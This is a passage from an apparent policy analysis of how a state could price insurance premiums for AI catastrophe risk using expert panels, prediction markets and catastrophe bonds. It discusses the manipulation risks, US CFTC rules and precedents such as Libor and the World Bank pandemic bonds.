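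The loading would also give the agency a lot of discretion. By choosing the weight, it could set any premium between $882 million and $3 billion without changing any expert's estimate. It could also choose which estimates to count. Bradley points out that theories of ambiguity offer little guidance on that choice, although it can decide the result. In hurricane modelling, one assessment for Florida's commission used 972 models. If an agency admits every conceivable model, the worst one may produce a premium that nobody can pay, but any rule for excluding models may look arbitrary.

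Bradley's solution is to have scientists rank sets of estimates by how much confidence the evidence supports, with wider ranges earning more confidence. The decision-maker would then choose how much confidence to require, with higher stakes calling for more. For AI, a legislature could fix that level and the weight in law before anyone sees the estimates. But the stakes are so high that this principle would pull the premium towards the highest estimates, and the state would need to decide whether it wanted that.

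### Ignorance that a developer can cure

Some of the disagreement arises because a developer keeps its incident logs closed or has never tested its safeguards properly. The rest concerns questions that no developer can settle alone, such as how AI systems that don't exist yet will behave. Reading one company's safety file would not have resolved the forecasters' disagreement in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A surcharge for this shared ignorance makes AI more expensive to develop, and a developer can't reduce the surcharge by being more open.

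Reinsurers, who insure insurers, already make a similar distinction. Those interviewed by Kunreuther and colleagues tended to refuse cover at any price if they suspected they were missing important information. If experts merely disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, the reinsurers would usually sell the policy but might charge more.

A state could follow the first half of that practice by forbidding new frontier training runs until the developer hands over its records. When the information already exists, this is better than a surcharge, because a rich company might pay $530 million a year to keep embarrassing records secret. A surcharge is more useful for information that a developer would have to create, such as the results of a long and expensive test of its safeguards, because an inspector can't easily order good research.

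The agency could charge only for ignorance that a developer can reduce by comparing the developer with the most open company in the industry. Suppose the panel has seen everything about that company and still gives a mean of 0.8% and a highest estimate of 2%. The gap of 1.2 percentage points roughly measures the ignorance that everyone shares. For the developer in the example, the gap is 2.1 points. Applying the 25% weight only to the 0.9-point difference cuts the loading from $530 million to about $230 million. The developer could remove the remaining charge by becoming equally open and well tested. The comparison fails if every company stays closed, because their secrecy looks like shared ignorance and nobody pays for it. The agency would need to use its inspection powers on at least one of them.

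For the shared part, the state should charge the mean and add nothing, because the mean already includes the most worried expert's estimate. Research could narrow the disagreement. Its results would help every developer, so an industry-wide levy is a better way to fund it than a surcharge on one company. The findings might raise premiums. If they showed that the 3% estimate was right, the state would have been undercharging by $2.1 billion a year.

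## Prediction markets as a source of catastrophe probabilities

In a prediction market, people bet money on their estimates. Traders don't need an agency's invitation, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it and profit if they are right. An agency could read the yearly probability for the example layer directly from the market price. Markets have a good record on elections and economic statistics, which happen often and have clear results. AI catastrophes don't happen often or have clear results, and American law will probably keep the most useful contracts off the exchanges.

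### How a price becomes a probability

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date. The exchange writes the terms and names the source that will decide the outcome. An American exchange then certifies to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, that the contract is lawful. The exchange can open trading the next business day without waiting for approval, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from June.

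Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes more than $10 billion of losses next year, and it trades at 1 cent. The buyer puts up 1 cent, the seller puts up 99 cents, and the exchange holds the dollar until it knows the outcome. A trader who believes the probability is q and buys at price p expects to gain

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

Traders want to buy if their probability q is above the price p and sell if it is below. The price settles where purchases and sales balance, which depends on how much money each side has. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution, a trader with wealth w buys w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts, where a negative number means a sale. Purchases and sales then balance when p is the average of everyone's q, weighted by wealth.

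If the five experts from the earlier example traded with equal wealth, the price would be 0.88 cents, the same as the arithmetic mean of their estimates. If the most worried expert owned half the money and the others shared the rest equally, the price would be 1.68 cents, and the premium would nearly double.

Weighting forecasts by wealth helps with elections because bad forecasters lose money and influence, but it works very slowly for rare disasters. Wealth shifts between traders of this kind only as fast as evidence builds up, so it would again take about 331 years without a disaster for those who believed the annual risk was 0.1% to hold 20 times the wealth of those who believed it was 1%.

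### What distorts the price

Suppose the true probability is 1%. The table shows how far each distortion alone could move the price. The sizes of the distortions are invented.

| Distortion | Price | Premium on the example layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 cent | $1.0 billion |
| A dollar is worth three times as much after the disaster | 2.9 cents | $2.9 billion |
| Nobody can collect after 40% of disasters | 0.6 cents | $0.6 billion |
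| Officials blame AI in only 60% of true cases | 0.6 cents | $0.6 billion |
| Sellers could earn 4% interest elsewhere | up to 4.8 cents | up to $4.8 billion |

Hedging can push the price of a catastrophe contract above the probability of the catastrophe. A hospital chain that would suffer in a catastrophe may knowingly pay more than the contract's expected payout, just as a homeowner does for fire insurance. The price rises above the probability if there are many such buyers and few speculators selling to them.

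A contract on extinction is worth nothing to a buyer, even if extinction is likely, because no one could collect afterward. This pushes the price down. A lesser disaster could also prevent a useful payout by closing the exchange or ruining the currency. One way around this is to pay the person who expects the catastrophe up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. But this is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and its terms depend on the borrower's credit and patience as well as on the risk.

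The exchange also has to decide whether AI caused the disaster. A gang might use an AI system to find a weakness in a power grid and do everything else by hand. An inquiry could take years and end in disagreement, as inquiries into the origin of Covid-19 have. Traders are betting on the announcement that settles the contract, so if officials are slow or reluctant to blame AI, the price will be too low.

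The last row shows the cost of tying up money until the contract settles. A seller who puts up 99 cents for a year to earn 1 cent makes about 1%, even if the disaster is impossible. If Treasury bills pay 4%, nobody has a reason to sell until the price passes 3.8 cents, which would mean a $3.8 billion premium even for an impossible disaster. For a five-year contract, the threshold is 17.8 cents. Exchanges can fix much of this by paying interest on traders' deposits, as the American exchange Kalshi has done. But if that interest is half a percentage point below what traders could earn elsewhere, a contract on an impossible event could still trade at 0.5 cents, which would add $500 million to the premium.

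### Too few traders and too many long shots

The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* puts sport at more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume. A contract on AI catastrophe would probably attract far fewer traders, and its price might reflect the view of whoever traded last.

An agency could subsidise the market with an automated trader that always offers a price. In the economist Robin Hanson's design, someone who moves the price from p to r receives b ln(r/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss, and b sets the size of the subsidy.

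Suppose the price is 1 cent, careful research shows the true probability is 0.3%, and b is $1 million. The researcher who corrects the price gains about $7,000 if nothing happens and loses $1.2 million if the disaster occurs, for an average gain of $3,400. The same $1.2 million would earn $48,000 a year in Treasury bills at 4%. Yet the correction would cut the premium by $700 million. To offer the researcher an average gain of $1 million, the agency would need to set b at about $290 million and could lose $1.3 billion if the disaster occurred. Developers would have much more to gain from trading than the researcher, but their gain would not come from making the price accurate.

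Contracts on unlikely events also tend to be overpriced. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought at less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. If buyers of a 1-cent contract lost 60% on average, the event's probability would be about 0.4% instead of 1%, and the premium would fall from $1 billion to $400 million.

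An agency should hesitate to apply this correction, because it is an average over all prices below 10 cents and comes mostly from contracts that settle quickly. Checking it at the much lower prices relevant to catastrophe risk would take a very large number of contracts. If 1,000 independent contracts each had a true probability of 0.1%, there would be a 37% chance that none paid. On an exchange that quotes only whole cents, the panel's three lowest estimates (0.01%, 0.1% and 0.3%) could not appear as separate prices.

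### Smaller disasters as proxies

An exchange could avoid the payoff problem and shorten the wait by listing contracts on smaller events. Suppose traders put the yearly chance of an AI incident costing more than $100 million at 30%, and of one costing more than $1 billion at 10%. If the chance falls by the same factor with each tenfold rise in cost, the chance of a loss above $10 billion is about 3.3%. The contracts on smaller events would settle often enough for the agency to check their calibration.

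The extrapolation is fragile, though. If the $1 billion contract traded at 8 cents instead of 10, the estimate for $10 billion would fall to 2.1%, and the premium would drop by $1.2 billion. The factor may also change as losses grow, because fraud and software failures probably cause most of the smaller incidents, while an engineered pathogen could cause the largest. Proxy markets are more useful for tracking whether incidents are becoming more common.

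### Contracts with a condition attached

Trades in a conditional contract stand only if a separate condition is met first. An exchange might list two contracts on the same disaster, one that applies if a developer delays its next model and one that applies if it doesn't. Once the developer decides, the exchange cancels all trades in the contract whose condition wasn't met and refunds the money. The two prices estimate the risk of the disaster with and without a delay.

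The difference between the market's risk estimates with and without a delay may not be the effect of delaying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that private tests of the model give alarming results. The developer delays in 90% of alarming cases and 10% of reassuring ones. After alarming tests, the risk is 2% without a delay and 1% with one, and after reassuring tests it is 0.2% and 0.1%. A delay halves the risk in both cases. Traders know all these figures but not the test results.

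The contract conditional on delay would trade at 0.72 cents, and the one conditional on release on schedule at 0.25 cents. Delay looks more dangerous because 69% of delays follow bad tests, compared with 3% of releases on schedule.

Both prices are correct as forecasts. An agency that knows only whether the developer delayed could charge $723 million after a delay and $249 million after an on-time release, and cover its expected losses. But the developer could then save $474 million a year by releasing a dangerous model on time. To reward delay properly, the agency needs to know how delay affects the risk of catastrophe.

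Publishing the test results before trading starts would remove this error, though the developer might have other private reasons for its choice. A more thorough remedy is to decide some cases by lottery and settle only the trades on those cases, because a random choice reveals nothing about the model. No sensible government would use a lottery to decide whether to release a dangerous system. It could randomly choose which developers receive extra inspections, but with so few companies it would learn at best how inspections affect small incidents.

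### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market pays traders according to a later forecast, so they can be paid without waiting for a disaster. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a market in which people forecast one after another, with a fixed chance that the market closes after each forecast. Nearly everyone's payment depends on how close they came to the final forecast. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should be the best informed.

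In a self-resolving market, honesty is each trader's best strategy if they expect the others to be honest. In theory, this solves both the wait for an outcome and the extinction problem. But traders could also do well by agreeing on any number they all expect the last trader to give. If the industry's conventional figure is 0.1%, someone with good evidence for 1% may lose money by saying so, while the others can collect without a catastrophe occurring. The Bayesian Truth Serum in Trout's proposed survey has a similar weakness. A self-resolving market could be useful for paying an expert panel to share its reasons, but its price deserves no more trust than the panel's own estimate.

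### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would forecast political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. Hanson helped design the market, which was to include conditional forecasts of how American policy would affect the region. Sample screens on its website also mentioned the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project on 28 July, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

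Critics found it grotesque to let people profit from murder. They also feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks, or place false bets to mislead the intelligence services. Defenders answered that violent events were a minor part of the plan and that the stakes would be too small to reward an attack.

That defence would not work for a market that sets premiums. If the stakes were small enough to be harmless, hardly anyone would earn enough to research a probability of 0.3%, and stakes large enough to pay for the research might also tempt someone who could cause the disaster to do so. The moral objection is weaker when the buyer is a hospital insuring itself, but an exchange open to the public can't restrict trading to people who would suffer a loss from the disaster.

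### What American exchanges may list

Since 2010 the Commission has had the power to block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The Commission proposed an automatic ban in 2024, withdrew the proposal in February 2026, and approved a case-by-case test on 4 December (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. A contract "involves" one of these activities only if an event within the activity determines whether the contract pays.

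The ban is no longer automatic, but the Commission expects to find contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). It must begin a review within ten days of listing and finish within 90, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If it issues no order, the contract can stay listed.

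A contract on terrorists releasing an AI-designed pathogen would almost certainly fail. So would one on a politically motivated cyberattack, even if an AI system wrote all the malware. The CFTC's June proposal gave a cyberattack that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than 24 hours as an example of terrorism.

A contract on AI losses above $10 billion from any cause is harder to classify. The CFTC's June proposal would treat a neutrally worded contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if one of these could trigger a payout, unless the terms excluded it. For example, a contract on whether a president leaves office would need to exclude assassination. If the Commission applies this reading under the final rule, an exchange would have to exclude attacks from its AI contract, and the price would leave out deliberate misuse, which the example layer covers. Yet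 the same proposal puts a contract on oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz outside the test, although a war could stop them. An exchange might argue that total damage from AI is a similar measurement.

Contracts on accidents seem easier to list, unless the accident itself breaks a law. It is unclear how the CFTC would treat a contract on an AI system breaking into a hospital's network without human instructions, because criminal law generally requires a guilty person. An exchange could avoid that question by basing the contract's settlement on an official act. The CFTC considers a contract on a fraudster's conviction acceptable because the court's judgment is lawful, even though the fraud was not. By the same logic, an exchange could list a contract on whether the state's AI indemnity pays a claim. This would suit a price-setter very well, but the CFTC might still judge the contract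 by the attack that led to the payment.

If a contract does fall under the test, its value for hedging and revealing information counts in its favour. Disputes over settlement count against it, as does trading on confidential information, since developers' staff would know far more than other traders about unreleased models. Under the June proposal, it also counted against a contract if the wider market could not obtain meaningful information about the event, so a developer that keeps its incident logs private would strengthen the case for banning a market in its own disasters.

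Contracts on benchmark scores, the number of incident reports or new AI laws should mostly fall outside the test. An agency that wanted a direct estimate might instead ask for permission to run a small research market. The Commission's staff gave the University of Iowa such permission in 1993 for its election market, where traders can invest no more than $500. With stakes that small, traders would take part mainly out of interest, much like the members of an expert panel.

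## Manipulation of markets when premiums depend on their prices

Most traders in a prediction market care about the price only because it affects the profit on their trades. But if the state set a developer's annual premium by multiplying the price by $100 billion, the developer would save $500 million a year by pushing the price from 1 cent to 0.5 cents.

Price manipulation, the simplest method, means selling contracts to push the price down, whatever the seller thinks of the risk. An engineer who buys at 0.5 cents after seeing an alarming test is insider trading, which moves the price towards the truth. Her trade mainly harms the traders who sold to her, and they may then leave the market. Outcome manipulation means changing the event or the official announcement that settles the contract. The price may then predict the settlement perfectly but give the agency little information about the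 danger.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader will sacrifice profit to bring the price close to a target. The other traders know roughly where the target is and correct for the push they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. The part of the push they can't predict adds errors to the price, which makes research more profitable. The extra research can make the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

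In a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that real-money markets should become more accurate as "more big money powers are known to want to manipulate them", if almost anyone can trade. The theory fits AI in one respect, because everybody would know that developers want a low price.

Other conditions are harder to meet. Hanson and Oprea's early draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders don't mind risk and can learn more by making an effort. Someone who buys a $1 contract at 0.5 cents when the true probability is 1% doubles their money on average, but loses all of it in 99 years out of 100. If the evidence is in a developer's closed records, outsiders may not be able to find it however hard they try.

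Laboratory results conflict. Hanson says two experiments confirmed the theory, but Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that determined, well-funded manipulators could ruin the accuracy of a market's price and mislead people who relied on it. The effect of manipulation may depend on whether traders know who has an outside interest. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, show that a market can often still combine all traders' information if everyone knows that one trader has a stake in the resulting decision. Some information is lost if the others are unsure whether that trader has a stake and the stake could be large.

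### The experiment on Manifold

The best field evidence comes from an experiment on Manifold, a site where users bet on thousands of questions in a currency called Mana. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 of the site's markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points in one group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five in another, and did nothing in the third. They placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, and recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. At the time, users could not turn Mana back into dollars, but could donate it to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar.

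| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push that traders had undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After two months, about 2.8 points of each five-point bet's effect remained. The bets were tiny because the researchers left out any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that other traders quickly undo such pushes. In a 1998 experiment with racetrack bets, the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

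Prices recovered more in busier markets. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets where the number of traders was above the median, and 17% in the rest. The gap was larger for recent trading, with 51% undone in markets that had been active in the previous day and 19% in the others. Traders also undid 47% of the push where Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere, though this difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, because traders who can see an independent estimate have less need to learn from the price. An agency could therefore protect a market by publishing its expert panel's estimate beside it, but the market would then add less information.

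Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment when Manifold introduced a currency that users could exchange for dollars at a rate of about one to one. They moved prices in 110 markets up or down by four points, spending an average of $15.72 per market and $1,729.20 in total. Prices in the raised markets stayed above those in the lowered markets on all six days with complete data. The gap seemed to close faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. Manifold closed most of these markets in February 2025, which cut the study short.

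The results don't transfer directly to a catastrophe contract. The cost limit excluded many markets with prices near 0 or 100%, and a 1% price can't fall by five points. The markets also averaged only 27 traders when the researchers placed their bets. A larger market would be more expensive to move, but in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push of a given size might last longer there because other traders would need more money to reverse it. The researchers also think their results understate the danger, since a real manipulator could bet repeatedly.

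Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with one very rich, biased trader. The trader could move the price temporarily, in proportion to its share of the market's money. The distortion lasted longer when the other traders followed the crowd or were slow to change their minds. The simulated traders received new, noisy evidence about public opinion at every step. Traders in a catastrophe contract might go years without comparable evidence, so they could be much slower to correct the price.

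### How deep the market would have to be

A manipulator gives money away by selling contracts for less than they are worth. Let q be the true probability, p the false price, L the size of the layer and N the number of $1 contracts that other traders buy at the false price. The developer saves (q − p)L on its premium and expects to lose (q − p)N on its trades, so its net gain is

(q − p)(L − N).

If the true price q is 1% and the false price p is 0.5%, each contract costs the developer half a cent on average. The developer breaks even at N = 100 billion contracts, where its expected loss equals the $500 million it saves in premiums. The gap between the true and false prices cancels out, so the break-even point is the same however far the developer pushes the price. To deter manipulation, the market must be about as deep as the layer it prices.

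No market in such a contract would come close. *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026) puts trading on all American prediction markets at $120.7 billion in October 2026, of which Kalshi had $98.15 billion. If sport still makes up 85% of Kalshi's trading, the rest of its trading came to about $15 billion. These figures count a contract again each time it changes hands, so they overstate how much traders would hold at once.

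The $100 billion result depends on several assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Contracts others must buy before manipulation stops paying |
|---|---|
| Basic case | $100 billion |
| The price falls steadily as the developer sells | $200 billion |
| The price sets the premium for three years | $300 billion |
| The developer loses 0.5% a year in interest on its collateral | $50 billion |
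| The developer loses 4% a year in interest on its collateral | $11 billion |
| Five developers split the premium and only one manipulates | $20 billion |
| The market price has a 10% weight in the premium | $10 billion |

Collateral requirements make manipulation harder. A seller at 0.5 cents must deposit 99.5 cents per contract, so selling 100 billion contracts ties up $99.5 billion, about three-quarters of what Anthropic has on hand. At 4%, the lost interest is about $4 billion a year. A developer could reduce that to about $11 million by selling just before the agency reads the price and buying the contracts back within a day.

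Opponents need much less cash, since 100 billion contracts at half a cent cost $500 million. But most of them would not put all their money into a bet that usually loses. The cautious traders with logarithmic utility described earlier would each spend about 0.5% of their wealth if they were certain that the true probability was 1%, so together they would need about $100 billion of wealth to absorb the developer's sales. If they put the probability at 0.75%, they would need twice as much wealth.

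An agency could try to use Hanson's automated trader to supply the market depth itself. At the $1 million setting used earlier, pushing the price from 1 cent to 0.5 cents would cost the developer an average of only $1,900. Raising that cost to $500 million would require a setting of about $257 billion, and the agency could then lose around $1.2 trillion if the disaster happened.

Manipulation costs the developer's shareholders even less if a disaster would bankrupt the company anyway. They lose nothing more when the exchange takes the collateral, because creditors and victims would have claimed that money. In years without such a disaster, they keep the half-cent from each sale. They may therefore profit from selling at the false price, however deep the market is. This mostly applies to disasters that cost more than $110 billion, because the state pays for losses inside the layer.

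### Changing the event or the settlement

A developer that has sold catastrophe contracts loses money if the catastrophe happens, which gives it another reason to prevent it. The developer also has a reason to hide its part in a catastrophe or persuade officials to blame something else. For example, if a power grid failed after an AI-assisted attack, the developer could pay for research attributing the failure to old equipment.

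Smaller proxy events are easier to influence. A company can delay an incident report until after a contract expires, or argue that the damage was just below $1 billion. In the earlier example, a 2-cent fall in the price of that contract cut the premium by $1.2 billion. Someone might also tamper with the source an exchange uses to settle contracts. In November 2025, an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance near the town of Myrnohrad, around the time a contract that relied on the map settled. The institute removed the edit the next day.

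Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyse two people, Alice and Bob, who each control half of an outcome. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both choose their actions. When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice does best by setting the price at her honest forecast. When he is likely to trade, she does better by setting a price that lets them both profit from coordinating their actions. In one version that price is always 20 or 80 cents, so it reveals very little about what she knows. Chakraborty and Das present this as a worst case. Their model resembles an industry of five developers more than an election with millions of voters.

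Traders can also manipulate contracts that guide a decision. An agency might ask traders how risky a model would be under a cheap safeguard and under an expensive one, then require whichever looks safer. A developer could buy the contracts conditional on the expensive safeguard to make the model look dangerous under it. The agency would then choose the cheap safeguard, and the developer's contracts would be void and refunded, so the manipulation would cost nothing. Othman and Sandholm proved that traders can gain from misreporting in such markets.

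The known remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain that the exchange must also divide each payout by the probability of the option chosen. If the agency picked the expensive safeguard only 1% of the time, a winning contract on it would pay $100 instead of $1. Traders would then have a reason to forecast honestly, but the agency would sometimes have to impose the safeguard it thought was worse.

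### What happened to Libor

For decades, banks set Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, even though they had a large financial stake in it. Libor determined the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

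The same banks held derivatives whose value depended on Libor, and their traders asked the colleagues who submitted the rates to adjust them. During the financial crisis, some banks also reported low rates to look healthier than they were. If one of the middle eight banks on a panel of 16 lowered its figure by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in that group, Libor fell by 0.01 percentage points. That was worth $250,000 on a three-month position of $10 billion. Discarding extreme submissions did not prevent this, because a false figure could move the rate without being extreme.

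Barclays agreed in 2012 to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities, and other banks paid billions more. Convicting individuals was harder. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of the trader Tom Hayes, because the judge had wrongly told the jury that a rate chosen partly for trading advantage could not be an honest opinion. A state that accused a developer of lying about a probability would have similar difficulty proving that the figure was not the developer's honest opinion.

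Manipulating a catastrophe market costs a developer money, because it must sell contracts for less than they are worth, whereas a bank paid nothing to submit a false Libor rate. But Libor also lacked depth, because banks had almost stopped making some of the loans it was supposed to measure. Regulators eventually replaced the dollar version with a rate based on more than $1 trillion of actual overnight loans a day. An agency has no comparable volume of trade in AI catastrophe risk to use.

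### Defences

An agency could use the average price over several months, so that a developer would have to keep the price down for longer. With a 60-day average, a push that disappeared after a day would save the developer only about $8 million. But if it faded as slowly as on Manifold, the developer would still save roughly two-thirds of the $500 million. A longer average would also respond more slowly to real news. If an incident suddenly tripled the risk, a 12-month average would take a year to fully reflect the change.

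Developers should probably be banned from the market, and the ban would have to cover their employees, investors, contractors and major suppliers. Otherwise, employees could sell to lower the premium, or buy and profit from a disaster they might be able to cause. The ban would exclude some of the best-informed traders, but the agency can get their information through inspections and protected whistleblowing instead.

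A new American rule should make such a ban easier to enforce. Gayed reports that the CFTC approved it on 23 November 2026. Exchanges will have to give the CFTC a daily file that lists each customer's name, address, occupation and employer, and identifies anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it. They must also report each contract's outcome, and the source used to settle it, by noon on the next business day. The new reporting system begins on 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), but exchanges have until about the end of November 2027 to start the identity files.

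The rule would expose a developer's employee who traded under their own name. It would be much less effective against a friend trading on the employee's behalf, or an account on a foreign exchange. If eleven investors linked to a developer owned equal shares of a fund, none of them would exceed the 10% threshold. And because the regulator receives the files privately, other traders still wouldn't know who was selling, and Chen and colleagues found that uncertainty harmful.

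Position limits stop one rich trader from dominating. Smart and colleagues note that PredictIt, an older exchange, limited each trader to $3,500 per market, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. A limit on the money at risk favors buyers when the price is very low. At 0.5 cents, $3,500 buys 700,000 contracts but is enough collateral to sell only about 3,500, so one buyer can offset 199 sellers. The limit would therefore hinder a developer trying to lower its own premium but help a rival trying to raise it, and it might leave the price too high even without manipulation.

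The agency could remove most of the motive to manipulate prices by setting the premium some other way and using the market only to trigger reviews. For example, it might review a developer whenever the average price stayed at more than double the agency's own estimate for a month. Pushing the price down would then save the developer money only if it prevented a review that would have raised the premium. If a review had a 20% chance of adding $500 million to the premium, preventing it would save the developer $100 million on average, so some motive to manipulate would remain.

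Rivals could also raise the price to trigger inspections, and in a thin market this would cost them little. The agency could limit market-triggered reviews to one or two a year for each developer. A false alarm would then waste some inspectors' time, whereas a manipulated price used directly in the formula could cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars.

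## Catastrophe bonds as a market price for AI disasters

An agency that finds prediction markets too thin could look at catastrophe bonds, whose buyers already stake billions of dollars on rare disasters. These bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Most cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and since 2023 a few have covered cyberattacks. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes that frontier developers issue them too. The interest investors demanded might then show how dangerous they thought each developer was.

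### How the money moves

In December 2025, the London insurer Beazley sponsored the largest cyber bond so far, meaning it was the party seeking protection. PoleStar Re, a special-purpose company in Bermuda, sold the bonds to investors for $300 million and holds the money as collateral, normally in safe, short-term investments. Every year investors receive the interest on the collateral plus a spread, which is in effect an insurance premium paid by Beazley.

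The bond pays Beazley if a single cyber event before the end of 2028 costs it more than an agreed amount. Beazley then receives some or all of the collateral, and the investors lose that part of their principal. Otherwise, the investors get all their principal back. Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* reports the terms of the three classes of notes investors could choose from.

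| Notes | Amount | Modelled expected loss per year | Spread per year | Spread divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Class B | $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Class C | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Beazley therefore pays about $25 million a year for cover that, according to the model, will return an average of $3.7 million a year. One reason for the high price is that a bond needs a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover, while a reinsurer can use the same capital to back many policies. Trout and colleagues estimate that bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

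In return, the money is certain to be there even if an AI disaster bankrupts the developer, because the collateral never belonged to the developer. Most catastrophe bonds pay out only once, though, so a developer that survived would need to find new cover when investors were most frightened.

### Triggers when the cause is in dispute

In the earlier example, a gang uses a developer's model to find a weakness in a power grid, then carries out the rest of the attack without the model's help. Several states lose power for a week, at a cost of $30 billion. The developer blames the utility, which had ignored a security patch for a year.

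A bond could pay when a court orders the developer to pay damages above a set amount. This trigger is the closest match to a state indemnity. But the grid case might take a decade, and catastrophe bonds usually last two to five years. Either the bond would expire before the judgment, or investors' money would stay locked up and they would charge for the delay. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster that ends in such a judgment is 1%, but only 40% of the judgments would arrive before the bond expired. The bond's expected loss would be 0.4%, and an agency that used this figure for the example layer would undercharge by $600 million a year. Settlements cause another problem, because a developer could offer victims generous terms at the investors' expense.

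A parametric trigger depends on a measurement instead, such as ten million customers losing power for three days. The bond could pay within weeks, and nobody would need to decide whether the patch mattered. But an ice storm could also set off the trigger, and a clause requiring AI to have caused the outage would bring the dispute back. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above some threshold. That trigger would miss the grid attack, because people directed the attack, and in other cases much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. Parametric triggers are easier to write for simple failures. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, lists a $13.75 million bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re that pays according to how long parts of major American cloud services stay down.

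An industry-wide trigger pays when total AI losses across all companies pass a threshold. This helps if the criminals used models from several developers, since nobody has to divide the blame. Someone must still decide whether the $30 billion was an AI loss. And if every developer's bond pays after the same event, the bonds all carry the same risk, so investors can't tell from their prices which developer is more careful.

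AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measured technical failure moves the collateral into escrow and nobody is paid until a court confirms liability. After the grid attack, this would freeze the investors' money quickly, but the victims would still have to wait for the court.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show that a trigger can differ greatly from the disaster people have in mind. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of them to raise emergency money for poor countries, with spreads of 6.5% on the safer notes and 11.1% on the riskier ones. The payout conditions included the number of deaths, their distribution across countries and the growth in cases, and no payout could come until 12 weeks after an outbreak began.

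An Ebola epidemic that started in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A separate cash fund did send money. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in the journal Nature that the design was bound to fail for Ebola. Covid-19 did meet the conditions, but only in April 2020, the month after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. Holders of the riskier notes then lost everything, and holders of the safer notes lost about a sixth. The bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

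Investors could reply that the bonds worked exactly as written, and that looser terms would have meant higher spreads. That is a fair defence of the contract, but the spread could still mislead anyone using it to estimate risk. It reflected the chance that an outbreak would meet every condition in a long document, which could be much lower than the chance of a deadly epidemic. An AI bond would have the same problem, and people would also argue about what caused the disaster.

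### A $500 million bond for a $100 billion layer

AI Frontiers assumes that an AI bond would have an expected loss of 2% of its collateral per year. It adds a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 because the risk is new and hard to model, so the developer's yearly payment is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14% of the collateral.

So the total is five to seven times the expected loss. The article's multiples come from historical bond data, where a multiple normally means the whole spread divided by the expected loss. By that definition, multiples of 4 to 6 would give a payment of only 8 to 12%.

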